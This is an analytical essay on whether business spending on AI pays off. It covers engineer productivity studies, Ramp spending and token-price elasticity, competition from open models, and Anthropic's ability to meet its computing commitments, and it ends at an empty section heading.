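A company that gains from its first $200 of AI per engineer can still lose money on the next $2,000. The best evidence on this is *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, which compares each engineer's heavier and lighter weeks of AI use for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, over five weeks in the summer of 2026. An engineer made about 10% more commits in a week with twice the usual number of tokens.

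If doubling the tokens caused the extra 10%, the gain would be worth about $1,667 a month for an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. Doubling spending from $200 to $400 a month would then be an excellent investment, but doubling it from $2,000 to $4,000 would lose money. The margin of error on the 10% runs from 2% to 25%, so the budget above which doubling loses money could be anywhere from $333 to $4,167 a month. The budgets of about $2,000 a month at Workday and Stripe are within that range, so those companies may be close to the most that is worth spending.

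Counting commits leaves out part of the benefit. In a survey of JetBrains staff, 89% of technical employees had used coding agents for something other than writing code, such as research, planning or analysing data. The technical employees reported saving a median of ten hours a week. But 59% also described the value of their week's work with agents as "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Of the employees who answered, 55% had dealt with colleagues' work that they suspected came from AI, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

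Other companies' spending has also grown much faster than their output. The JetBrains study cites figures showing that the company with the doubling target increased its AI spending at least twenty-fold to get about twice the pull requests. It also cites Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineers' work and found that the heaviest tenth of AI users completed nearly three times as many pull requests a week as the lightest tenth, but that each one cost about 300 times as much. Jellyfish was comparing different people, and the heavy users may have had harder jobs.

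A US export order made it possible to test whether a better model is worth having. From June 12, 2026, it cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 programmers who had been using it. Most of them switched to an older Anthropic model that scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Because the government had forced the change on everyone, the programmers' own choices couldn't explain why the higher-scoring model had not got more work done.

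The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, which could be chance. But this measure had little room to rise, since the programmers were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, the person who wrote the pull request also did the merging in 95% of merges. Fable 5 may have produced better code or handled harder problems, but these figures wouldn't show it.

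### Evidence on whole companies

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data from Revelio Labs, a company that estimates employment from online professional profiles. Their sample has 21,559 American firms, of which 5,633 had started paying for AI regularly. They ranked these adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months and compared each firm with similar spenders that had not yet started.

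In the two years after adopting AI, the third of firms that spent the most on it employed about 10.2% more people than the comparison firms, and 12% more in entry-level jobs. Employment did not change significantly at the other two-thirds. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, attributes the gains to a learning curve, because they appeared 6 to 12 months after adoption and then grew.

Selection could explain much of this result. The firms in the top third were small, with an average of 27 employees, so a 10% gain is fewer than three people. They were already growing by about 9% a year before they adopted AI. Firms that started paying for AI were also more than three times as likely to have venture funding as firms that never paid for it, and a start-up that has just raised money will probably hire staff and buy AI tools at about the same time.

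The comparison with later adopters removes some of this bias, but not the effect of a funding round that leads a firm both to buy AI and to hire. The AI tools are also unlikely to have caused so much hiring by themselves, because they cost so little. The top third initially spent only $33.67 per employee per month, about 0.3% of their average salary, though this rose after the first three months. After 18 months they had about 32% more staff than the comparison firms.

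Employment also doesn't measure profit, since a start-up can hire people with investors' money while its losses grow each month. The study has no data on revenue or profit, and it doesn't test whether very heavy spending pays off, because its "high-intensity" group begins at a tiny fraction of what the top 1% now spend.

Other evidence is less favourable to workers. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens cite a study of payroll records that found a 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a review, SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be part of the cause. Young people could be finding more jobs at the small firms in Ramp's data and fewer elsewhere.

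In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 to official employment records. AI chatbots saved the workers about 3% of their time, but had no effect larger than 1% on earnings or recorded hours. If employers had turned the time saved into extra output, that output would have been worth many times what the median American firm spends on AI. The records don't show whether employers did this, and the surveys predate agents that can complete long tasks.

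Managers' spending plans are weaker evidence of returns, because a manager may raise the budget to keep up with competitors without having measured any profit. Still, few buyers seem to think they have wasted their money. In the survey for Madrona's *Enterprise AI Report* (2026), 74% of enterprises planned to increase AI spending over the next year and only 1% planned to cut it.

### The claim that 95% of projects fail

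In the summer of 2025, a report from a research group at MIT, *State of AI in Business 2025*, alarmed investors by claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Menlo Ventures disputed this in December, citing rapid growth in spending, but that growth isn't evidence of a return.

The MIT group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly known AI projects. Its 5% figure is the share of organisations that had put a custom or specialised AI tool into regular use with a measurable effect on the business. About 60% had looked into such tools and 20% had run a pilot, so roughly a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% includes the 40% that had never looked into one.

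The same report was more positive about general chatbots, which about 40% of organisations had put into use. It also checked for an effect on profit only a few months after each pilot, so it would have missed slower gains and any that nobody was measuring. The claim is good evidence that companies found it hard to build specialised AI tools in early 2025. It doesn't show that 95% of AI spending was wasted, and it predates the agents that now account for most of the spending.

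### Where the money comes from

A company can pay for AI with new money or with money it would otherwise have spent on software or wages. Menlo Ventures estimates that new budgets funded 55% of the increase in AI spending over the past year. The increase was about $144 billion at an annual rate, so about $79 billion was new money and $65 billion came from existing software and labour budgets.

A survey by another investor, Battery Ventures, found that 78% of respondents were paying for AI at least partly by moving money from existing technology budgets. This can be consistent with Menlo's figure, because Battery counted companies and Menlo counted dollars. A company that adds $90 of new money to $10 from its software budget is one of the 78%, although 90% of its AI spending is new. In a survey by the investor Madrona, 45% of enterprises had a separate budget for AI, roughly 20% were taking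 money from hiring, and roughly 20% were taking it from software.

New money has no fixed limit, but it has to come from profits or investors. A company will keep spending it only if AI raises revenue or the company expects it to. New money is also the easiest of the three sources to cut, because the company can return to its old budget without replacing any software or rehiring anyone.

AI can take only part of the software market, because companies will still need systems to keep their accounts and customer records. Menlo's 2025 edition put that year's $37 billion of AI spending at 6% of the worldwide market for subscription software, which implies a market of about $620 billion. AI spending is now running at $176.8 billion a year, equal to nearly 30% of that.

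Procurement records suggest that spending has begun to shift from older software to AI. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets* reports that AI providers accounted for 8% of spending in data from Zip, which sells software for managing purchases. AI's rising share doesn't prove that the money came from older software, because total budgets may have grown too. Software companies are also trying to keep their customers' money by charging for their own AI features. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 36% of customers' spending on such features was billed by usage, up from 24% a year earlier.

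Wages are the largest of the three sources. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that AI coding could cost more than the average programmer's salary by 2028. Under the break-even rule, AI at that price would have to double each programmer's output or let the company employ fewer programmers. Some companies may manage this, but the heavy adopters in Ramp's data have so far been hiring more engineers, so most of them have probably not paid for AI by cutting staff.

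Even when AI replaces workers, AI developers may receive only a small part of the savings. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens describe earlier research by Stevens on companies that hired freelancers through online marketplaces. After ChatGPT appeared, each dollar these companies cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only about three cents of extra spending on AI. At that rate, replacing $100 billion of wages would bring in $3 billion of AI revenue. Agents use far more tokens than the chatbots of that period, so the share is probably higher for engineers today. But the cheaper AI is compared with the worker it replaces, the more the customer saves and the less of the wage bill reaches AI developers.

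## Will businesses spend more as AI gets cheaper?

By late October 2026, businesses on Ramp were paying an average of 56 cents per million tokens, about half the March peak of $1.15. A lower price makes more uses of AI worth paying for, but AI developers also earn less from existing uses. A price cut therefore raises their token revenue only if use grows more than enough to make up for it.

### October's figures and the price elasticity

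Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. When a developer halves its price, its revenue rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

| Price elasticity | Tokens bought after the price halves | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more | down 29% |
| 1 | 100% more | unchanged |
| 1.07 | 110% more | up 5% |
| 2 | 300% more | up 100% |

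Kharazian reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October and that the average price per million tokens fell 21% over the latest month. Together, these figures imply that customers bought about 29% more tokens (1.0165 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.29). At the lower price, use had to grow 26.6% to keep spending level.

Economists calculate elasticity for large changes with logarithms, because a 50% price cut needs a 100% rise in use to cancel it:

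ln(1.287) ÷ −ln(0.79) = 0.252 ÷ 0.236 = 1.07

Investors who expect falling prices to help the industry often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that people can use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper. But revenue does not necessarily grow as fast as use. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, points out that the volume of lighting rose 25,000-fold while revenue from it stayed flat as a share of the economy, whereas spending on copper grew.

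*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a bank that has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI. If the supplier cuts its prices tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its budget is still $2 million. A manager who wants a bigger budget has to persuade the finance chief to spend more on a product that has become cheaper. Cheaper tokens can also change what software developers build, for instance by making it affordable for an agent to call a model hundreds of times per task. Spending would then grow because companies were buying something new.

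### Why this is not a demand curve

A demand curve shows how much customers would buy at different prices if nothing else changed. In October, more firms started paying for AI, customer service teams were buying more of it, and many customers were moving work between models. The 29% rise in use reflects these changes as well as lower prices.

The two figures also aren't exactly comparable. According to TechInformed, Ramp's measure of AI spending includes subscriptions and rented chips as well as tokens, while the 21% applies only to tokens and may not cover the same four weeks.

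The average price can fall even when no seller has changed a price, because agents mostly reread stored text, which is cheaper. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much as stored input, and output costs 28 times as much, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The table applies those ratios to an invented chatbot user and an invented agent.

| Kind of token | Price per million | Share of chatbot's tokens | Share of agent's tokens |
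|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | $0.10 | 0% | 90% |
| New input | $0.80 | 80% | 9% |
| Output | $2.80 | 20% | 1% |
| Average price per million | | $1.20 | $0.19 |

A company that moves from the chatbot to the agent pays 84% less per token, but its total bill may well be higher. Agent users on OpenRouter also came to pay less per token than chatbot users. In early January, agent users paid $1.00 per million tokens and chatbot users paid $0.82. By November, agent users paid $0.12 and chatbot users paid $0.41.

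Estimates of elasticity therefore vary enormously, depending on what the researchers compare.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter | Cheap and expensive models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, cited by Dubach | Short-run responses to price on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud | just above 1 |
| Kharazian's October figures | One month on Ramp | 1.07 |
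| OpenRouter's totals | January to November 2026 | about 2.2 |
| Tunguz | Ramp's customers, apparently over a year | 4.3 |

The first estimate is low because expensive models are usually better, so customers buy them despite the price. It does not predict how use would change if a developer made the same model cheaper. Tunguz attributes all the growth in use to lower prices, including any that came from better models. Tunguz's estimate is also higher than the elasticity of about 2.8 implied by the article's own figures, which show tokens growing 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues set out to measure how customers respond to price, so their study deserves the most weight here, although long-run responses could be larger.

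OpenRouter also offered temporary discounts on Luna and Terra, two of OpenAI's cheaper models. In posts from late August, it reported that many customers kept using the models at full price and that average daily use was higher after the discounts than during them. A few very large customers accounted for most of the increase. A discount can evidently bring in lasting business, but use would probably have grown anyway, and the test had no comparison group.

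### Spending during 2026

In the spring, companies were buying more tokens and paying more for each one. Silicon Data's index of the average price customers pay roughly doubled between late 2025 and late May, when it peaked at $2.07 per million tokens. Customers were choosing more expensive models for more demanding work. An elasticity calculated for those months would suggest that higher prices led companies to buy more, which is another reason not to read such estimates as a demand curve.

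Some companies began to control their costs before the price fell. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Amazon and Meta closed their internal rankings of token users in May and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code. Spending still rose quickly. *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations*, a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses Ramp's data to show that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms rose nearly 50% in July.

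OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% at the end of July, and Anthropic announced price cuts in August. Token use kept rising in August and September, but spending on tokens stayed flat. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Kharazian as saying that this had never happened before in Ramp's data. By late October, Silicon Data's index had fallen 54% from its peak. Spending on Ramp reached a new record that month, but by only 1.65%. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1%, and on Anthropic's 0.5%.

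EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use on OpenRouter rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison, to the week of November 16, while spending did not change. The price elasticity on the platform fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth.

Ramp's figures for the heaviest spenders are less steady than its totals, partly because many transactions reach Ramp late.

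| Month | Top 1%, first published figure per employee | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | about $8,570 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,400 |
| October | $10,200 | – |

The later figures for August and September are calculated from the growth rates that Ramp published a month afterwards. Ramp has raised its July figure by a third. There still appears to be a sharp fall in August, but October is now only about 3% above July. The figures show a three-month pause, not a sustained decline.

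### Ramp's case for a lasting slowdown

Kharazian made the pessimistic case in a series of monthly letters. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published in August, focused on Claude Fable 5, which Kharazian called the best model ever released. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses had bought from Anthropic over the previous month and 11.4% of the spending, so a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending.

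Kharazian concluded that Ramp had found an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. The sample has more technology companies than Ramp's usual one, so uptake among ordinary firms was probably even lower. But a month is a short time to judge a product that the US government had recently blocked, and companies often test a new model before giving it to all their staff. Hua's finding that programmers completed about as much work without Fable 5 is more worrying for Anthropic, because it suggests that many buyers had no strong reason to pay double.

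The September letter described customers moving to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. Some employers had found models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet good enough and made cheaper models the default for all staff. Evans explains in *Ways to think about token pricing* that nobody knows how far this will go, because some tasks already work well on a small, old model, others improve with every new one, and the future mix of the two is unknown.

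Analysts at other firms have reached similar conclusions. In May, Goldman Sachs (2026) forecast that token use would grow 24-fold by 2030. According to 许, by September 25 it estimated that use had already grown about 18-fold since December, but that demand for the profitable frontier models had grown only half as fast. That estimate is based partly on data from OpenRouter, whose traffic has grown far faster than the industry's. By comparison, tokens processed across all Google products grew 6.7-fold between May 2025 and May 2026. The gap between frontier and other models is therefore more informative than the 18-fold total.

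Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, changed position in 2026. In June, his *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) argued that falling prices were raising total spending, and cited the doubling of Silicon Data's index as proof. But the index measures the average price per token, so its rise showed that customers were buying more expensive models, not that they were spending more in total. Later that month, Apollo warned that if token costs fell towards zero, there would not be enough revenue for all the large cloud companies, even if demand for computing surged.

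Businesses were spending a record amount in October, and the heaviest users were paying thousands of dollars per employee, so there is plenty of demand at prices well above zero. Growth in spending, though, has depended on use rising faster than prices fall. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, also from October, went further than this evidence supports when it suggested that unlimited demand may exist only when computing is "effectively free".

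### Evidence against a lasting slowdown

Spending on frontier models has started to recover. Their share of spending on Ramp rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October. If those shares apply to all AI spending on Ramp, businesses spent about 4% more on frontier models in October than in September, and about 4% less on other models. Customers were still willing to pay for the best models, while cheaper models supplied more tokens for less money.

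New uses are also appearing. Kharazian attributes a modest pickup in spending growth to customer service teams, but doubts that they alone could produce large gains for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Holidays may explain some of the August fall. Many engineers take time off that month, and Ramp has seen similar dips in November and December. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) argues that this effect is small. Anthropic would have needed about 8% more revenue in the third quarter to match the previous quarter's growth in dollars, while the last Christmas dip, about 20% for two weeks, reduced the quarter's total by only 3%. The comparison is rough because summer holidays are spread over more weeks. But slow growth in October is hard to blame on holidays, because it is a normal working month.

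An earlier pause ended quickly. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of firms paying for AI had stuck at 45% in November 2025. Kharazian thought then that another rise would need a leap in technology or something comparable. The share reached a record 46.8% by January (Ramp, 2026) and 56.8% by October. The arrival of capable agents probably helped. Unlike the recent pause in the amount firms pay, though, the earlier one was in the number of paying firms.

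### How Menlo and Ramp can both be right

Menlo Ventures' finding that spending on AI grew 5.4-fold can be consistent with Ramp's 1.65% for October because the two figures cover different periods. Menlo compared the whole of 2025 with the annual rate in September 2026. Its totals work out at an average of $2.75 billion a month in 2025 and $14.7 billion in September. Menlo's growth rate would be the same if spending had reached $14.7 billion a month in July and stayed there until September.

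Ramp's own data show similar growth over a longer period, with Tunguz reporting a 4.7-fold rise in spending, not far below Menlo's figure. Most of that growth came before August. At October's pace, spending would rise by about 22% over a full year, which would be fast for most industries but a sharp slowdown for this one.

The two sources also cover different buyers. Ramp's records miss many contracts that large companies sign directly with developers, and purchases through cloud providers' marketplaces, which supply nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Large companies could still be increasing their spending while Ramp's customers economise. Anthropic's total revenue includes both groups. SaaStr estimates that it grew by about 3 to 4% a month in August and September, faster than Ramp's figures for those months but far slower than in the spring.

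### Competition from cheaper models

Most of the cheapest competitors are open-weight models. Their makers publish the trained model, so any company with suitable chips can run it and sell access. Competition among these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. Evidence on how much businesses use these models varies widely by source.

| Source | Open models' share of use | Share of spending |
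|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 78% of tokens | about a quarter |
| Menlo Ventures, cited by Dubach | 19% of enterprises' tokens | 4% |
| Ramp, August 2026 | platforms that offer them: 6.4% of firms paying for AI | – |

OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, and its users are mostly software developers and start-ups. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5 to 10% of the world's tokens. OpenRouter's data is therefore a poor guide to large companies, which usually buy through cloud providers. Ramp's 6.4% may also overstate open-model use, because the platforms Ramp counts sell closed models too.

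The shares imply that an open-model token costs about a tenth as much as a closed one on OpenRouter and about a sixth as much in Menlo's figures. If a company that pays Anthropic $1,000 a month moves 30% of the work to an open model at a tenth of the price, Anthropic loses $300, the open model's host gains $30, and total spending falls by 27%. The company would then have to use 37% more AI, split in the same proportions, to spend $1,000 again.

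Open models can lower developers' revenue even when few customers switch. OpenAI cut Luna's price three days after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open Kimi K3 model, according to 许, and OpenAI's finance chief says Luna is now cheaper than some Chinese open models. Customers can use that comparison to bargain without leaving OpenAI.

Competition between the closed developers also affects prices. Roytburg reports that in early September OpenAI's average price was 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic's was 90 cents. Kharazian believed that Anthropic had some power to charge more, but that this power was weakening as OpenAI won more of the market on price. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI, a third large seller, to push prices down further. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, also points to token-efficient models built for particular business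 tasks.

Developers could keep the savings from cheaper tokens by charging for results, but only where customers had few good alternatives. If a developer charged a dollar for each completed customer request, its price would not have to fall when its tokens became cheaper, unless a rival offered to complete the same request for 50 cents. OpenAI's finance chief has said that she would like to move business customers to pricing based on results.

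### Do agents work at weekends?

AI agents working without supervision could use tokens outside office hours. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) and Ryan Stevens of Ramp looked for this by measuring the share of each week's tokens used on Sunday. That share would be 14.3% if use were spread evenly across the week. It was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for card payments. Kharazian and Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

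The result is good evidence that most business tokens don't come from agents running around the clock, which is the pattern SaaStr describes among the heaviest spenders. But weekend use may have grown even though its share fell. If total use grew fivefold between the two quarters, the number of tokens used on Sundays more than tripled.

The data can't show whether a person is supervising an agent, either. As one reader pointed out under the article, customers send most of their requests on weekdays, so an agent that answered them all without human help would also be busiest from Monday to Friday. OpenRouter's high figure for agents' share of tokens doesn't show whether they were supervised, because the company classifies agents by behaviour, such as how often they use tools and how quickly they send the next request. An agent that a programmer starts on Friday morning and checks at lunchtime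 would behave the same way as an unsupervised one. To separate supervised from unsupervised work, Ramp would need to know who started each task and who checked the result.

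## Can the AI developers meet their computing contracts?

Customers can cut their AI spending within weeks, but AI developers have signed computing contracts that run for many years. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus and its November amendments contain enough detail to estimate how much revenue the company needs to meet its contracts. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so the figures for OpenAI come from press reports.

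### Anthropic's income and costs

Anthropic had more revenue in the first three months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | −$8.1bn | Yes |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | No |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $1.0bn | No |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | No |

The 2026 figures are from Rijo, and the first quarter is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

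Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of Anthropic's computing costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts all computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, and Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. That leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research and the company's own use of its models. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but this exceeds the $8.9 billion total, so it probably covers the whole research budget, including salaries.

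Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so its finances improved quickly as sales grew. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic attributed the fall in this share to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had booked in advance. But if revenue in the first half of 2026 had been 30% lower and the computing bill unchanged, computing would have taken 78% of revenue.

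In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two items. The first was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The second was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts.

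Anthropic did not give the size of that premium. If short-term computing cost 50% more, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the saving would have turned the loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion. Companies don't usually pay extra for computing at short notice unless they are short of it, so the loss is not a sign of weak demand.

Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes the donation charge and staff pay in shares. Nolan reports that this profit rose slightly from the second quarter but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue.

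The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, again because of the convertible notes. If an investor lends a company $100 in return for a note that converts into ten shares, and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the note is worth $300. Accounting rules make the company record the extra $200 as an expense, although it pays out nothing. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the cost falls on the other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts this type of expense at $21.9 billion for the quarter. It has almost no effect on whether Anthropic can pay for computing.

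### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Anthropic's reported commitments grew during the autumn from the $518 billion in the draft prospectus. Kahn estimated as much as $750 billion from the October version, including deals to lease chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives totals of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. Part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of contract, but some of it is new, including a rise in the commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

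Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). By contrast, about $213.8 billion is in arrangements that can be terminated or that start only if certain conditions are met. Much of the rest is for Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to be cheaper than renting at short notice. These figures leave out a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

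Anthropic's customers have promised far less, because consumption pricing still supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In June, signed contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter pace and about 15% of what Anthropic has to pay for its commitments over the next twelve months. Anthropic therefore has to meet long-term commitments with revenue that customers can mostly cut at short notice.

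So far, customers have chosen to buy more. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, so last year's customers were paying about nine times as much in total. But most of that growth came during the rush to adopt agents, and customers could still cut their spending.

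Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this way of buying computing at a conference in December 2025. A developer has to book capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it books too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it books too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand disappointed.

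This is a sensible rule, but outsiders don't know Anthropic's forecasts, so they can't check whether it has followed the rule. The company has also signed many of its largest contracts since then, after growth that may have made even its low scenario high. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments.

### How much revenue the contracts require

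The $900.9 billion is spread over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

To find the revenue that Anthropic needs in a year, divide that year's payments by the share of revenue it can afford to spend on computing:

revenue needed = payments ÷ share of revenue spent on computing

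In the first half of 2026 the share was 55%, and Anthropic roughly broke even on operations. A share of 75% would be affordable only if staff and other costs grew much more slowly than revenue. The table uses both shares and assumes that payments are spread evenly within each period.

| Period | Average payments per year | Revenue needed per year at 55% | Revenue needed per year at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
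| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7bn | $129bn | $94bn |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $117bn | $213bn | $156bn |
| 2031–2045 | $30bn | $54bn | $40bn |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter, slightly less than the first year's contract payments. To reach $129 billion over the next twelve months, its revenue would have to grow by about 27% every quarter. This is possible, since it grew by 47% in the third quarter. But SaaStr estimates that it grew by only 3 to 4% a month in August and September. At 3.5% a month, revenue over the next twelve months would be about $88 billion, and the contracts would take 80% of it. Mowshowitz thinks growth has probably picked up again since September.

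Revenue would have to grow fastest in the first year, by 27% a quarter. From then until 2030, it would have to grow by about 27% a year. The payments probably won't be even, though. If they rise steadily, the bill for 2030 would be about $140 billion, and Anthropic would need some $260 billion of revenue that year to keep computing at 55% of revenue.

The low figures for the 2030s are a poor guide to Anthropic's future costs, because it will almost certainly sign new contracts as the current ones run out. Some of the payments over the next few years will replace short-term computing that Anthropic already buys at a rate of $20 billion a year, so the table overstates the increase in its costs. But the table also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion of contracts with no fixed amount and any computing that Anthropic has yet to order.

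Falling prices make all of these targets harder to reach. Without price cuts on new models and contractual discounts, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion between the second and third quarters instead of $5.4 billion.

### How long the cash would last

Anthropic doesn't have to pay for everything out of current revenue. It had $131 billion of cash and short-term investments in the autumn, and Nolan reports $146.6 billion including a credit line. Its initial public offering on November 19 raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should go to the company, since existing shareholders were selling only 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cash, short-term investments and share sale together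 give it about $210 billion.

A simple model can estimate how long the money would last if growth stopped. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's expenses other than computing were about $16 billion a year, including some pay in shares. The model assumes that these costs take $20 billion a year in cash, that payments are spread evenly within each period, and that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its existing commitments. It excludes interest and tax.

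| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Share of commitments that Anthropic pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $67.8bn (third-quarter pace) | All | Cash runs out in mid-2030 |
| $51.5bn (24% lower) | All | Cash runs out in late 2029 |
| $67.8bn | 76% | About $69bn left at the end of 2030 |

In the first row, Anthropic uses $23 billion of its savings in the first year and then $69 billion a year. The second row uses the revenue that would be lost if the heaviest-spending 1% of businesses cut their AI spending by 30%. The third assumes that Anthropic escapes all $213.8 billion of the conditional and terminable commitments, spread evenly over time.

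Even with no growth, then, Anthropic could probably pay its bills for more than three years. That is a much safer position than a comparison of $900.9 billion with a year's revenue suggests. But the model's results depend on when the payments fall due, and the contracts with no fixed amount could shorten the period considerably. The model also assumes that Anthropic would keep spending its shareholders' money on computing it doesn't need. Shareholders would probably demand cuts long before the cash ran out, and Anthropic would find it hard to raise more.

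### Research, resale and minimum-spend contracts

About 73% of Anthropic's computing goes to research and internal use. Cutting research would save money only if Anthropic also let short-term rentals lapse, ended contracts that it can terminate, or didn't sign new ones. It has to pay for its other contracts whether or not it uses the computing. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the research runs on each kind of contract.

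Research capacity is more useful as a reserve for growth. If Anthropic could use all of its computing to serve customers, it could handle more than three times as much use without renting more. This would help it reach the revenue targets, though some research chips may not be suited to serving customers.

A long cut in research would also reduce Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from its newest models. If it stopped developing models, it could save a lot of money for a few months and then lose customers to OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research, which suggests that management would cut research only as a last resort.

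Anthropic might instead rent its spare computing to other companies, as SpaceX does. SpaceX develops its own AI models and also rents computing to Anthropic. As long as short-term computing is expensive, a company with spare capacity could probably find a tenant quickly. But Anthropic is most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI is weak, and its competitors would then have some too. If it could resell $20 billion of capacity for only half of what it pays, it would lose $10 billion. It would also need contracts that let it sublet the computing.

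The remaining option is to make customers commit as well. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving businesses to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, in which they promise to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens. This would guarantee Anthropic income for more of the period in which its own payments are due. To cover even half of the payments due by the end of 2030, customers would have to promise about $226 billion, 21 times the amount they had promised in June. The discounts also reduce revenue per token, and a start-up that runs out of money can't pay its minimum. The amount customers have promised since June will be one of the more informative figures in Anthropic's future accounts.

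### OpenAI's losses and SpaceX's two roles

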